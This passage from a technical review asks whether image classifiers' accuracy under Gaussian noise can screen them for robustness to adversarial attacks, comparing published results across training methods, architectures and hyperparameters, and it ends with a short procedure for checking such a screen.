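The attacker's knowledge matters too. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on two ImageNet networks with a max-norm budget of 4/255. Eleven attacks fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on more than 40% of images, but none reached 17% on an adversarially trained one. Across nine defended models, from a weak ResNet-18 to the strongest on the RobustBench leaderboard, those that resisted AutoAttack better generally also resisted black-box attacks better. A noise test that predicts AutoAttack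 results is therefore probably a reasonable guide to black-box robustness.

An exception was a defence that combined a robust network with an ordinary one. It ranked in the top two under AutoAttack, but seven black-box attacks fooled it more often than they fooled simpler adversarially trained models. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the attackers' substitute models resembled the ordinary network.

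The choice of substitute also changed the results for other models. When Djilani and colleagues used robust substitutes, one attack's success rate against the most robust network rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. Robust substitutes were less effective for attacking an ordinary network, so the substitute should resemble the target. Attias and colleagues' unregularised substitute therefore probably made their regularised models look more robust than they are. The term "black-box" covers too many attacks to define a threat model, since the same models became more robust to some black-box attacks but not to SimBA.

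The norm can matter even more. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* studies an attacker who may change only a few pixels, but to any colour. Changing 20 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels alters at most 60 of its 3,072 values, but can move the image a Euclidean distance of 7.7. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 typically moves it 5.5 by changing every value slightly, and almost never produces a change concentrated in so few values.

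The paper's attack uses gradients to pick candidate pixels and keeps a change only if it brings the model closer to an error. By changing 20 pixels, it cut the accuracy of five networks built to resist max-norm changes to between 3.1% and 8.5%. Two networks trained on pixel-sparse attacks kept 34.8% and 58.0%. The network that fell to 3.1% is probably the same one that kept 67% in Al-Najjar and Jelasity's max-norm tests.

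Those two networks also show signs of masked gradients. The better of two runs of a standard gradient attack reduced their accuracy to 75% and 81%, while a black-box random search reduced it to 35% and 61%. A developer who checked the noise test against the gradient attack alone would be using accuracy scores that are much too high.

The new attack takes up to 30,000 forward passes per image at 10,000 steps, and the standard group of sparse attacks takes up to 70,000, so a noise test that predicted robustness to them would save a lot of compute. Gaussian noise is a poor candidate. Salt-and-pepper noise is more like the attack because it sets scattered pixels to black or white, but the developer would still have to check its ranking of models against results from real sparse attacks.

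## Comparing models trained in different ways

A noise test is least reliable when the settings being compared include ordinary training, noise training and adversarial training. Noise training prepares a network for the test itself, so it can raise the network's noise score a lot while barely changing its resistance to attacks.

### What each kind of training improves

Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained one, and noise-trained networks of the same architecture. During noise training, each image got its own noise level, drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit.

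On average, noise training and adversarial training both increased the noise level that produces a 1% error rate and the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Noise training had the larger effect on the noise level, and adversarial training on the distance. The ratio of noise level to distance therefore depends on the training method, so ranking a noise-trained and an adversarially trained network by noise level gives the opposite order from ranking them by distance.

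The noise scores differed widely. Each score is the average accuracy over the five strengths of a distortion in CIFAR-10-C. Shot noise is stronger on brighter pixels, and impulse noise is a form of salt-and-pepper noise. The overall average leaves out plain Gaussian noise.

| Training | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Low contrast | All distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.3% | 53.3% | 92.2% | 76.3% |
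| Adversarial | 82.8% | 68.8% | 77.0% | 80.9% |
| Noise, σ up to 0.1 | 91.8% | 81.5% | 58.9% | 81.2% |
| Noise, σ up to 0.4 | 84.6% | 84.5% | 41.5% | 74.7% |

The network trained on mild noise scored 9 points higher on shot noise than the adversarially trained one, but the adversarially trained network did better under PGD. Adversarial training also did better under PGD in Rice and colleagues' comparison, by a wide margin.

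### When the noise test puts the best model last

The noise test did even worse on ImageNet. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary ResNet-50 further with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5) on half of the images. In another version, a small generator network learned to produce the pixel noise that most confused the classifier, while the classifier learned to withstand it. The paper compared both with the ordinary network and with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from earlier work. The Gaussian noise in the table has σ between 0.08 and 0.38, and the attacks ran for 200 steps.

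| Training | Clean | Gaussian noise | Attack, Euclidean budget 0.12 | Attack, max-norm budget 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 29% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 58% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Learned noise | 75.7% | 65% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 21% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

The adversarially trained network is the best under both attacks but the worst in noise, so a noise screen that passed only the top half of the networks would have rejected it. Kendall's τ between the noise column and either attack column is 0. Without the adversarially trained network, τ is 1.

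The size of a model's gain in robustness to noise is also a poor predictor of its gain in robustness to attacks. Rusak and colleagues measured how long a random noise vector had to be before the network changed its answer. The median was 39 for the ordinary network, 75 after Gaussian noise training and 137 after training on learned noise. Switching from Gaussian to learned noise nearly doubled the median but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point under the Euclidean attack and half a point under the max-norm attack.

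The budgets were tiny because Rusak and colleagues only wanted to check that noise training had not made the network easier to attack. A max-norm budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step, or a thirtieth of 8/255. That budget already cuts the ordinary network's accuracy from 75% to 18%, so the noise-trained networks would probably score close to zero at the usual budgets.

Lower clean accuracy explains part of the adversarially trained network's poor noise score. Dividing noise accuracy by clean accuracy gives 0.34 for that network and 0.39 for the ordinary one, so the gap narrows but the ordinary network still scores higher. Rusak and colleagues also used the released JPEG files, so the comparison might change if the noise were added in memory.

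A network can also be as robust to noise as an adversarially trained one and have almost no resistance to attacks. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet images sorted into five broad classes. They trained one network on ten common distortions, including Gaussian noise, blur and rotation. The scores below are accuracy on the changed images divided by accuracy on clean images, so 1 means no loss of accuracy.

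| Training | Gaussian noise | PGD transferred from another network | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Ten distortions | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| PGD attacks | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.42 |

The last two networks have practically equal noise scores, but one of them fails almost completely under white-box PGD. Both would pass a noise screen, so an attack is needed to tell them apart.

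A developer can't make the test fair to a network trained on Gaussian noise by switching to another kind of noise, such as salt-and-pepper. Laugros and colleagues also trained separate networks on Gaussian, salt-and-pepper and speckle noise, and each scored at least 0.96 on all three kinds, while the ordinary network scored between 0.79 and 0.87.

### Overfitting to one noise level

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) found in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that a noise-trained network can perform well at one noise level and worse at others, which they call σ-overfitting. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.05 on every image, then measured its average loss on 1,000 test images at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and higher on both sides, including on clean images.

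Training on noise with σ = 0.05 lowers the average loss at a Euclidean distance of about 2.8 from the original image, where nearly all the noisy copies lie. It doesn't guarantee anything about closer images, including all those within reach of an attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. Adversarial training uses the worst point it can find within the budget, and the adversarially trained network showed no σ-overfitting.

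Adding noise to only half of the training images reduces the problem. With the best noise level for each method, this raised clean accuracy from 92.5% to 93.2% and CIFAR-10-C accuracy from 80.5% to 85.0%. It did not remove the problem on a 100-class version of ImageNet, where the loss at σ = 0.2 was about 1.6 times the loss at σ = 0.45.

Testing a noise-trained network only at its training noise level shows it at its best. Testing at several noise levels is much safer. A network that does better at moderate noise than at low noise has probably overfitted to the training noise.

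The details of noise training can matter as much as the choice to use it. Ford and colleagues and Rusak and colleagues both trained an Inception v3 on ImageNet with noise of up to σ = 0.4 and tested it on the same JPEG images corrupted with Gaussian noise. Noise training raised accuracy by less than 4 percentage points for Ford and colleagues, but from 42.0% to 60.8% for Rusak and colleagues. Ford and colleagues trained from scratch and added noise at a random level to every image, whereas Rusak and colleagues started from a trained network, used a fixed noise level and left half of the images clean.

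### How strong the adversarial training was

The attack budget used in adversarial training also affects the noise score, but a larger budget doesn't always improve it. Kireev and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with Euclidean budgets from 0.01 to 1 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, where the Gaussian noise has σ between about 0.04 and 0.10.

| Training budget | Gaussian noise | Fog | Average over 15 distortions |
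|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 47.1% | 88.5% | 74.6% |
| 0.05 | 76.0% | 80.8% | 81.9% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 77.5% | 83.4% |
| 0.2 | 85.1% | 71.5% | 82.9% |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 61.5% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 78.4% | 54.1% | 73.7% |

Kireev and colleagues note that adversarial robustness doesn't extend much beyond the budget used in training. The network trained at 0.5 should therefore do much better than the one trained at 0.1 against an attack with a budget of 0.5. But their noise accuracies differ by only 0.4 points, which a developer would reasonably ignore. The network trained at 1, which ought to resist larger changes, has a lower noise accuracy than both.

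These are expectations, since Kireev and colleagues give no attack accuracies for the series. Testing with stronger noise would probably favour the models trained with larger budgets, because accuracy at the milder noise levels in the average mostly reflects clean accuracy.

### Gaussian noise and averages over many distortions

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training improves robustness to random distortions. Some of the disagreement comes from averaging results for Gaussian noise with results for blur, fog, low contrast and other distortions that have little in common with it. Each row of the table compares an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one.

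| Study and networks | Gaussian noise | Average over distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Kireev and colleagues, CIFAR-10, Euclidean budget 1 | 47.1% → 78.4% | 74.6% → 73.7% |
| Laugros and colleagues, five classes, PGD | 0.81 → 0.95 | 0.85 → 0.85 |
| Rusak and colleagues, ImageNet, AlexNet | 11.4% → 20.1% | 21.1% → 22.2% |
| Rusak and colleagues, ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 35.7% → 35.2% | 45.0% → 35.0% |
| Rusak and colleagues, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 29.3% → 20.5% | 39.2% → 29.1% |

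Laugros and colleagues concluded that adversarial robustness and robustness to common distortions are independent. Their averages support this, but all four of their adversarially trained networks did much better in Gaussian noise, with scores between 0.91 and 0.96. These networks did worse on low-contrast and shifted images, and the gains and losses cancelled out in the averages.

Fog and low contrast lower average accuracy the most. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 got 5.8% of foggy images right, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary network. The ResNet-152 lost ten points on average but only half a point on Gaussian noise. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks rely more on broad patterns than on fine detail, and fog and low contrast probably disturb those patterns.

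Even for Gaussian noise alone, the results partly disagree. Adversarial training helped a great deal on CIFAR-10 and on the five-class images, but it had no effect on the ResNet-152 and harmed the ResNet-50. The ImageNet noise was much stronger, with σ up to 0.38 instead of about 0.10, which may explain part of the difference. The AlexNet was also a special case, because its training used single changes that each fool the network on many images.

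Kireev and colleagues point out that most earlier studies used published robust networks without adjusting the attack budget. In their CIFAR-10 tests, training with a max-norm budget of 8/255 gave 73.8% average accuracy on distorted images, slightly below ordinary training, while 1/255 gave 82.7%. Adjusting the budget this way makes sense for robustness to fog and blur, but would be a mistake for robustness to attacks of 8/255.

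A developer who wants to predict robustness to adversarial attacks should therefore rank networks by their performance on Gaussian noise alone. Including fog and contrast in the score mainly adds differences unrelated to the distance to the nearest error.

### Digits and the max norm

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resists small max-norm changes but does poorly under Gaussian noise and other kinds of noise. When Ford and colleagues restricted the noise to the 100 directions in which digits vary most, its accuracy was 47.1%, compared with 63.3% for an ordinary network. It was more accurate than the ordinary network only when they randomly warped the digits (93.2% against 89.5%).

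Rusak and colleagues used a set of distorted digits to test the same max-norm network and one trained on attacks with a Euclidean budget, comparing each with an ordinary network of the same architecture. On impulse noise, the max-norm network had 55% accuracy, compared with 96% for its ordinary counterpart, while the Euclidean network had 97%, compared with 96%. This suggests that the exception comes from the max norm. Treating each pixel as black or white gives much less protection against an attacker who can change a few pixels a lot.

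Noise training worked better on MNIST than on ImageNet. On MNIST, Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained network kept 89.2% accuracy against attacks with a Euclidean budget of 1.5, compared with 73.2% for the ordinary network. Against attacks with a max-norm budget of 0.1, the noise-trained network kept 73.6% and the ordinary one 55.8%. A noise test would have ranked these two networks correctly.

### Noise inside the network

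Some methods add random noise to a network's internal values instead of its inputs. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. They recorded how the values in the second layer changed when they distorted the images, then added random noise with the same pattern of variation to that layer. They froze the layers up to that point and retrained the rest on clean images.

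The table compares this correlated noise with two simpler kinds, one with a separate strength for each neuron and one with the same strength for all neurons. The attacks have a budget of 0.16.

| Noise in the second layer | APGD | Square Attack | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6% | 59% |
| Same strength everywhere | 4% | 59% | 62% |
| Separate strength per neuron | 8% | 71% | 70% |
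| Correlated | 33% | 75% | 82% |

All three tests give the same order, but the columns describe different networks. Preble and colleagues fitted the internal noise to the distortion in each column, and used four times as much noise variance for the attacks as for Gaussian noise. The agreement shows that the same kind of internal noise helps in each case, but it is weaker evidence that one network's noise score predicts its own accuracy under attack.

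The change in training between the first two rows raised accuracy under Square Attack from 6% to 59%. Under Gaussian noise, the gap between them is 3 points, which is within the margin of error, so a noise screen could easily have missed the improvement.

Preble and colleagues also fitted the internal noise to images with Gaussian noise and attacked the resulting networks. Under APGD with a budget of 0.04, these networks scored 69%, compared with 72% for networks fitted to APGD. At a budget of 0.18, they scored 33%, compared with 25%. Fitting the noise to Gaussian-noise images can therefore protect against attacks, at least in a small network. But since the internal noise is random, an attack that averages its gradients over many draws might lower these scores. Ordinary adversarial training did better, scoring 74% under PGD at a budget of 0.1, compared with 57% for correlated noise.

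### Evidence from many networks

*PRBench*, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, covers 13 training methods and seven datasets, and measures accuracy under four attacks and under random changes. Adversarial training usually did better on both measures than methods designed for random noise. The noise-oriented methods had higher clean accuracy and did well under random changes, but were less robust to attacks.

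In a set of networks trained in different ways, a network with a high noise score may be robust to both noise and attacks, or it may have been trained on noise and be robust only to noise. A newer method tries to achieve both kinds of robustness. It runs several PGD attacks on each image, which takes more compute, and trains on the misclassified input with the largest region of other misclassified inputs around it.

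These results seem to conflict with the CIFAR-10 comparisons in which noise-trained networks did best in noise. The strength of the test noise may explain the difference. When all test images were counted, the benchmark's PGD-trained ResNet-18 did better than its noise-trained ResNet-18 only at the stronger noise levels. Test noise stronger than the training noise probably gives a fairer comparison, as long as the networks still score well above chance.

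Zhang and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks have a larger gap between training and test performance than noise-trained ones. Scores on training images could therefore favour the adversarially trained networks, so the developer should run the noise test on images that none of the networks saw during training.

### When to trust the comparison

The noise test is most reliable for comparing networks trained with the same method and, for adversarial training, the same norm and budget. When methods differ, it is safest to rank the networks from each method separately. If thirty settings are split evenly among three kinds of training, the developer can run the attack on the best five of each kind. This takes as many attacks as testing the top fifteen overall, but it would have kept Rusak and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 as a candidate.

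Sometimes the developer has to compare groups directly, for instance because there is only enough compute for a few attacks. The comparison is more reliable if the networks have similar clean accuracy and none was trained on noise.

Higher accuracy in Gaussian noise is good evidence of robustness to stronger attacks if the training method never used noise. When adversarial training raises a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy in Gaussian noise from 47% to 84%, the developer can be fairly confident that the nearest errors have moved further away. If adversarial training doesn't improve accuracy in noise, as with the ImageNet networks, the developer should test the network with adversarial attacks before rejecting it.

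## Comparing architectures and training hyperparameters

The noise test should do fairly well in everyday screening, where a developer keeps the training method fixed and changes the architecture or a hyperparameter such as the learning rate. None of the networks being compared has been trained on noise, and Paiton and colleagues found that architecture affects the distance to the nearest error and the curvature of the decision boundary much less than the training method does. Published results mostly support this expectation for networks that already have some robustness, but they are much less encouraging for networks that have almost none.

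### 6,466 architectures with ordinary training

Jung and colleagues tested every network in NAS-Bench-201, a set of small image classifiers built for research on neural architecture search, the automated search for the best network design. Each network repeats one small block of layers, and the designs differ only in the block's six connections. Each connection can be a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection (which passes its input on unchanged) or nothing. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct.

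The networks were trained normally. Jung and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD, APGD and Square Attack on each one at max-norm budgets from 0.1/255 to 8/255. They also measured its accuracy on the 15 distortions in CIFAR-10-C, which include Gaussian noise. Networks with the same number of parameters had average accuracies under attack ranging from 20% to 41%, so design affects robustness substantially.

The rank correlation between these networks' accuracy in Gaussian noise and their accuracy under PGD or APGD would directly measure how well a noise test ranks architectures by adversarial robustness. Nobody seems to have published it, but the data are public and the calculation would take very little work.

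The closest published figures compare clean accuracy, FGSM and PGD. In *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained the same 6,466 architectures again, this time on PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255, and called the results NAS-RobBench-201. They calculated Spearman's coefficient for both sets of networks on CIFAR-10, with FGSM and PGD both at 8/255.

| Scores compared | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
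|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy and FGSM | 0.891 | 0.989 |
| Clean accuracy and PGD | 0.322 | 0.985 |
| FGSM and PGD | 0.487 | 0.998 |

With ordinary training, FGSM is a poor guide to PGD, even though both use the same gradients, norm and budget. The two rows for clean accuracy also show that checking a score against a weak attack can be misleading. A score that closely tracked clean accuracy would agree with FGSM at almost 0.9 but with PGD at about 0.3.

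### What choosing by a weak attack loses

Jung and colleagues also measured how much robustness a developer loses by using a weak test to choose an architecture. They ran several standard search programs on the 6,466 networks, first looking for high clean accuracy and then for high accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 1/255. They then tested the chosen networks under stronger attacks.

The networks chosen for clean accuracy had about 18% accuracy under APGD. Those chosen by FGSM had 21% to 23%, depending on the search program. The best architecture in the set reached 54%, so choosing by FGSM gained 3 to 5 of the 36 percentage points available. A developer who compared only the two searches would see an improvement and might be satisfied with it, without knowing that another design was more than twice as robust.

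The comparison is slightly unfair to FGSM, because a developer would also care about clean accuracy, and the most robust design under APGD may not be the most accurate. It is still a reason for caution about the noise test, because FGSM is more similar to APGD than noise is, yet it missed most of the available gain. Noise might do better, since a single gradient step can fail for reasons unrelated to the distance to the nearest error, but this would need checking.

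### The floor problem

A network with ordinary training misclassifies nearly every image under a strong attack. In *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025) point out that Jung and colleagues' networks have close to zero accuracy under PGD at 8/255, and even lower accuracy under APGD and Square Attack, and argue that such scores are uninformative.

If two networks get 10 and 12 of 10,000 attacked images right, the difference is well within chance, so the attack doesn't rank them reliably. A low rank correlation between the noise and attack results would then be almost no evidence about how well the noise test works.

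Ranking networks by their accuracy under attack can also favour bad ones. A network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label has 10% clean accuracy, and it keeps that 10% under any attack because its output never changes. A strong enough attack would reduce the accuracy of all useful networks with ordinary training to below 10%, so the constant network would rank above them.

Wu and colleagues found something similar when they attacked adversarially trained networks with PGD at increasing budgets. They grouped the architectures by how many of the six connections were empty and tested the most robust one from each group.

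| Empty connections | Clean accuracy | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 48.3% | 17.7% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 47.1% | 17.4% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 44.4% | 16.0% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 53.2% | 31.9% | 13.9% | 1.9% |

The network with four empty connections is by far the worst at 8/255 and the best at 32/255. A noise test that ranked the four networks correctly at 8/255 would look badly wrong at 32/255.

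If an attack reduces every setting's accuracy to nearly zero, the developer can compare the noise test with an attack at a smaller budget, where the accuracies are spread out. This is reasonable if the developer cares about robustness at the smaller budget. If only the larger budget matters, none of the settings is robust enough, and the developer needs a different training method more than a better ranking.

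### Architectures with adversarial training

Adversarial training removes the floor at the usual budgets, which allows a direct comparison. In the largest published test of the noise screen, Wu and colleagues measured accuracy on the most severe Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, with σ of about 0.10, for all 6,466 networks. It agreed very closely with accuracy under PGD, with a Spearman correlation of 0.981 at a budget of 3/255 and 0.961 at 8/255.

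The result is less impressive compared with the other scores. The table shows how well each score ranks the networks by accuracy under PGD at 8/255.

| Score | Correlation with PGD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Snow | 0.989 |
| Clean accuracy | 0.985 |
| JPEG compression | 0.984 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.961 |
| Impulse noise | 0.936 |
| Fog | 0.918 |
| Low contrast | −0.574 |

Clean accuracy, which the developer already has, ranks the networks better than the noise test does. Eleven of the 15 distortions also do better than Gaussian noise. These scores probably agree so well because they mostly reflect each network's overall quality as a classifier, and the designs range from very poor to good. Low contrast is the exception. At its most severe level, it left most networks with little accuracy, so it also has a floor problem, and a developer who screened with it would tend to choose the worst designs.

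Wu and colleagues note that the clean and adversarial rankings agree well for the weaker architectures but differ more among the stronger ones. The differences there are small. The table shows the average result of 100 searches, in each of which a program could look up the scores of 150 networks.

| Score used to choose | Search method | PGD accuracy at 8/255 of the chosen network |
|---|---|---|
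| Clean accuracy | Random | 47.0% |
| PGD accuracy | Random | 47.1% |
| Clean accuracy | Local search | 47.8% |
| PGD accuracy | Local search | 48.1% |
| Best network in the set | – | 48.2% |

Local search starts from one design and repeatedly moves to a better neighbouring one. With adversarial training, choosing by clean accuracy instead of PGD accuracy lost at most 0.3 points. With ordinary training, choosing by the wrong score lost more than 30 points of robustness, though at a much smaller budget. The choice of screen therefore matters least for adversarially trained networks, which is also where the noise test works best.

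Clean accuracy after ordinary training may be an even better way to compare architectures. It had a correlation of 0.970 with the same architecture's PGD accuracy after adversarial training, slightly higher than the correlation for a noise test on the adversarially trained network itself. Feng and colleagues say that their adversarial training takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training, so a developer could screen designs with ordinary training and adversarially train only the best few. The ordinary networks' accuracy under PGD at 8/255 is a much worse guide, since its correlation with that of the adversarially trained versions was only 0.382.

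These results all come from one family of small convolutional networks tested on small images. Wu and colleagues did not test vision transformers, a newer kind of network that splits the image into patches. The designs a developer would seriously consider are also usually closer in quality than those in NAS-RobBench-201.

### Scores that need no training

A noise test requires a trained network, and training takes most of the compute in a comparison of architectures. Building NAS-RobBench-201 took about 107,000 GPU-hours for 58,000 networks (three datasets with three random seeds each), or nearly two GPU-hours per network. Researchers have therefore looked for proxies they can calculate from a network's untrained weights.

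Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, tested 15 such proxies on Jung and colleagues' networks. Some were as simple as the number of parameters, while others measured how strongly the output or loss reacts to small changes in the input or weights. On CIFAR-10, individual proxies correlated less with accuracy as the attacks grew stronger, from FGSM to PGD to APGD.

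They also fit a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict accuracy from all 15 proxies at once. They trained it on 80% of the architectures and tested it on the rest. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the predictions explained, with every attack at 1/255.

| Dataset | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
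| CIFAR-100 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet16-120 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Clean accuracy was the easiest to predict on every dataset. The stronger gradient attacks were hardest to predict on CIFAR-10, but FGSM was hardest on ImageNet16-120, a set of small ImageNet images from 120 classes. A proxy that works on one dataset therefore needs to be checked before it is used on another. The random forest also can't serve as a screen on its own, because fitting it required attack results for about 5,200 trained networks.

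Feng and colleagues designed a proxy specifically for robustness. It combines an estimate of how quickly the network will learn with a measure of how sharply the gradient of its loss changes when the image changes slightly. If the loss curves steeply around an image, an attacker can increase it more with a small change to that image.

On Jung and colleagues' networks, the proxy had a Kendall's τ of 0.38 with accuracy under each of the four attacks at 0.1/255. At larger budgets, the correlation rose to almost 0.5 for FGSM, weakened for PGD and disappeared for APGD and Square Attack. Feng and colleagues attribute the weaker correlations to the floor problem. To avoid it, they built Tiny-RobustBench, a set of 223 adversarially trained networks from a different and more widely used family of designs. On these networks, their proxy had a τ of 0.33, compared with 0.23 for the best of seven existing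 proxies and −0.29 for the worst.

The proxy can be useful despite a τ of only 0.33 because it takes so little compute that a developer can score a very large number of designs. Feng and colleagues scored 1,000 random architectures in about 25 minutes on one GPU, then adversarially trained the highest-scoring one, which reached 50.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best earlier method they compared it with reached 48.6%, and a ResNet-18 reached 43.2%.

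Because the proxy does not account for how training goes, it has a known tendency to favour designs without skip connections, which are often hard to train. A noise test on the trained network would probably detect a training failure, but so would clean accuracy.

### Learning rates that help against one attack and hurt against another

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, varied four training hyperparameters and measured robustness to two kinds of black-box attack with a max-norm budget of 8/255: a transfer attack built on ten substitute models of various architectures, and Square Attack with 500 queries per image. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, had the clearest effect for a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

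| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Transfer attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

Lowering the learning rate helped against the transfer attack and hurt against Square Attack. The changes were largest for groups of networks trained on separate parts of the data, with their outputs averaged. With three such networks, accuracy under the transfer attack rose from 2% to 66% as the learning rate fell from 0.4 to 0.001. Accuracy under Square Attack rose from 20% to 48% as the learning rate rose from 0.0001 to 0.1. Zimmer and Karame report these gains as "up to 64%" and "up to 28%", meaning percentage points. The trends were the same but smaller on ImageNet.

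They explain the opposite trends by how smooth the loss is around each image. Small learning rates tend to produce networks whose loss curves more sharply. For an attacker who searches on the model itself, sharper curvature brings errors closer. An earlier result that Zimmer and Karame use puts a lower limit on the length of the smallest change δ that causes an error:

‖δ‖ ≥ c/‖g‖ − 2σ_F c²/‖g‖³

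Here c is how much the loss must rise before the label changes, g is the gradient of the loss at the image, and σ_F is the largest curvature of the loss (unrelated to the noise level σ). The limit shrinks as the curvature grows, so smaller changes to the image can be enough to change the label.

Transfer attacks depend instead on how similar the target's gradients are to those of the substitutes. Zimmer and Karame measured this as the cosine between the gradients of a network trained at the default learning rate and those of networks trained at other rates. The median was about 0.25 at high learning rates and approached 0 at low ones. At low rates, an attacker's examples therefore push the image in a direction that has little effect on the target, even though the target has errors close by.

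Zimmer and Karame tested 15 learning rates on the single network, which gives 105 pairs of learning rates to compare. Square Attack and the transfer attack order 82 of those pairs in opposite ways (Kendall's τ = −0.74), so any single score must disagree with one of the attacks on each of the 82. A noise test that ranked the learning rates perfectly for Square Attack would rank them almost backwards for the transfer attack.

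Zimmer and Karame did not run a noise test, so it is unclear which attack's results it would match. Noise does not depend on a substitute model, so unusual gradients do not help a network in a noise test. This suggests that noise accuracy would track accuracy under Square Attack. But in Attias and colleagues' experiments, noise accuracy improved along with accuracy under transferred FGSM, while accuracy under SimBA, which searches on the target itself, did not improve. Which attack the noise test tracks may well depend on the hyperparameter.

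The robustness from a low learning rate is also fragile. The substitutes all used default hyperparameters, and an attacker who trained them at a low learning rate might get gradients closer to the target's. I would therefore trust the Square Attack column more as a measure of how far away the errors are, although 500 queries is few for that attack.

A developer who cares about both attacks can score each setting by the lower of its two accuracies. Zimmer and Karame did this in a search over 100 combinations of the four hyperparameters. Their best single network had 87% clean accuracy, 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under Square Attack. Adversarial training did much better, with 69% and 68% under the two attacks. Because it improves robustness to both, one score is more likely to track both when settings differ in the amount of adversarial training than when they differ in learning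 rate.

### Effective dimensionality

A different way to connect noise and attacks is to look for a property of the trained network that predicts both. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tried effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in the space of weights that the data have pinned down. It is

N_eff = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + z),

where the λᵢ measure how sharply the loss curves along each direction when the weights change, and z is a small constant. A direction with λᵢ much larger than z adds almost 1 to the total, and a direction in which the loss is nearly flat adds almost nothing.

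The researchers calculated effective dimensionality for 19 networks from five families on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for networks from three families on ImageNet. They then tested the networks in Gaussian noise with σ from 0.05 to 0.4, and under PGD and AutoAttack at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. They divided each accuracy by the network's clean accuracy. Networks with lower effective dimensionality generally kept more of their clean accuracy in all three tests.

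The relation between dimensionality and robustness was clear for noise on every dataset but less consistent for the attacks. The ResNets on ImageNet and the VGG networks on CIFAR did not fit the trend under AutoAttack, and some VGG networks with higher dimensionality did better under PGD. A noise test might therefore rank the VGG networks differently than PGD would, although Khachaturov and Mullins did not compare the two rankings directly.

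The shared trend with effective dimensionality is weaker evidence for the noise test than it looks. If noise accuracy and attack accuracy each have a correlation of r with effective dimensionality, their correlation with each other can be as low as 2r² − 1. For r = −0.9 this minimum is 0.62, so noise accuracy would still predict attack accuracy fairly well. For r = −0.7 it is about −0.02, so both could follow effective dimensionality fairly well and still be uncorrelated with each other.

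The tests also used different standards. Khachaturov and Mullins counted a prediction under AutoAttack as correct if the right label was among the network's top five, but required the right label to come first under PGD and noise. The top-five standard is very lenient on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

The relation between effective dimensionality and relative accuracy under attack was tighter among ResNet-18 and two wider networks that differed in their adversarial training. After Khachaturov and Mullins removed outliers, mostly poorly trained networks, effective dimensionality explained at least 73% of the variation in relative accuracy. Relative accuracy was about 5.5 points higher for each drop of 10 in effective dimensionality.

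They also found that larger networks tended to be more robust than smaller ones from the same family, but that size was a weak predictor of robustness across families. If the noise test behaves the same way, a developer should rank the networks in each family separately, as with training methods.

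## Checking the screen on a few settings and acting on it

Published results suggest when noise scores and attack results are likely to agree, but a developer's own settings may behave differently. The most direct way to find out is to run the stronger attacks on a few of those settings.

1. Train every setting and run the noise test on all of them at several noise levels.
2. Pick six to ten settings spread over the noise ranking, from best to worst, and run the strong attack on them.
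3. Compare the two orders, then do the same with clean accuracy in place of noise accuracy.
4. If the noise test would have kept the settings that did best under attack, let it reject the lowest-ranked of the others. If not, attack every setting.
5. Attack a few of the rejected settings anyway, chosen at random.

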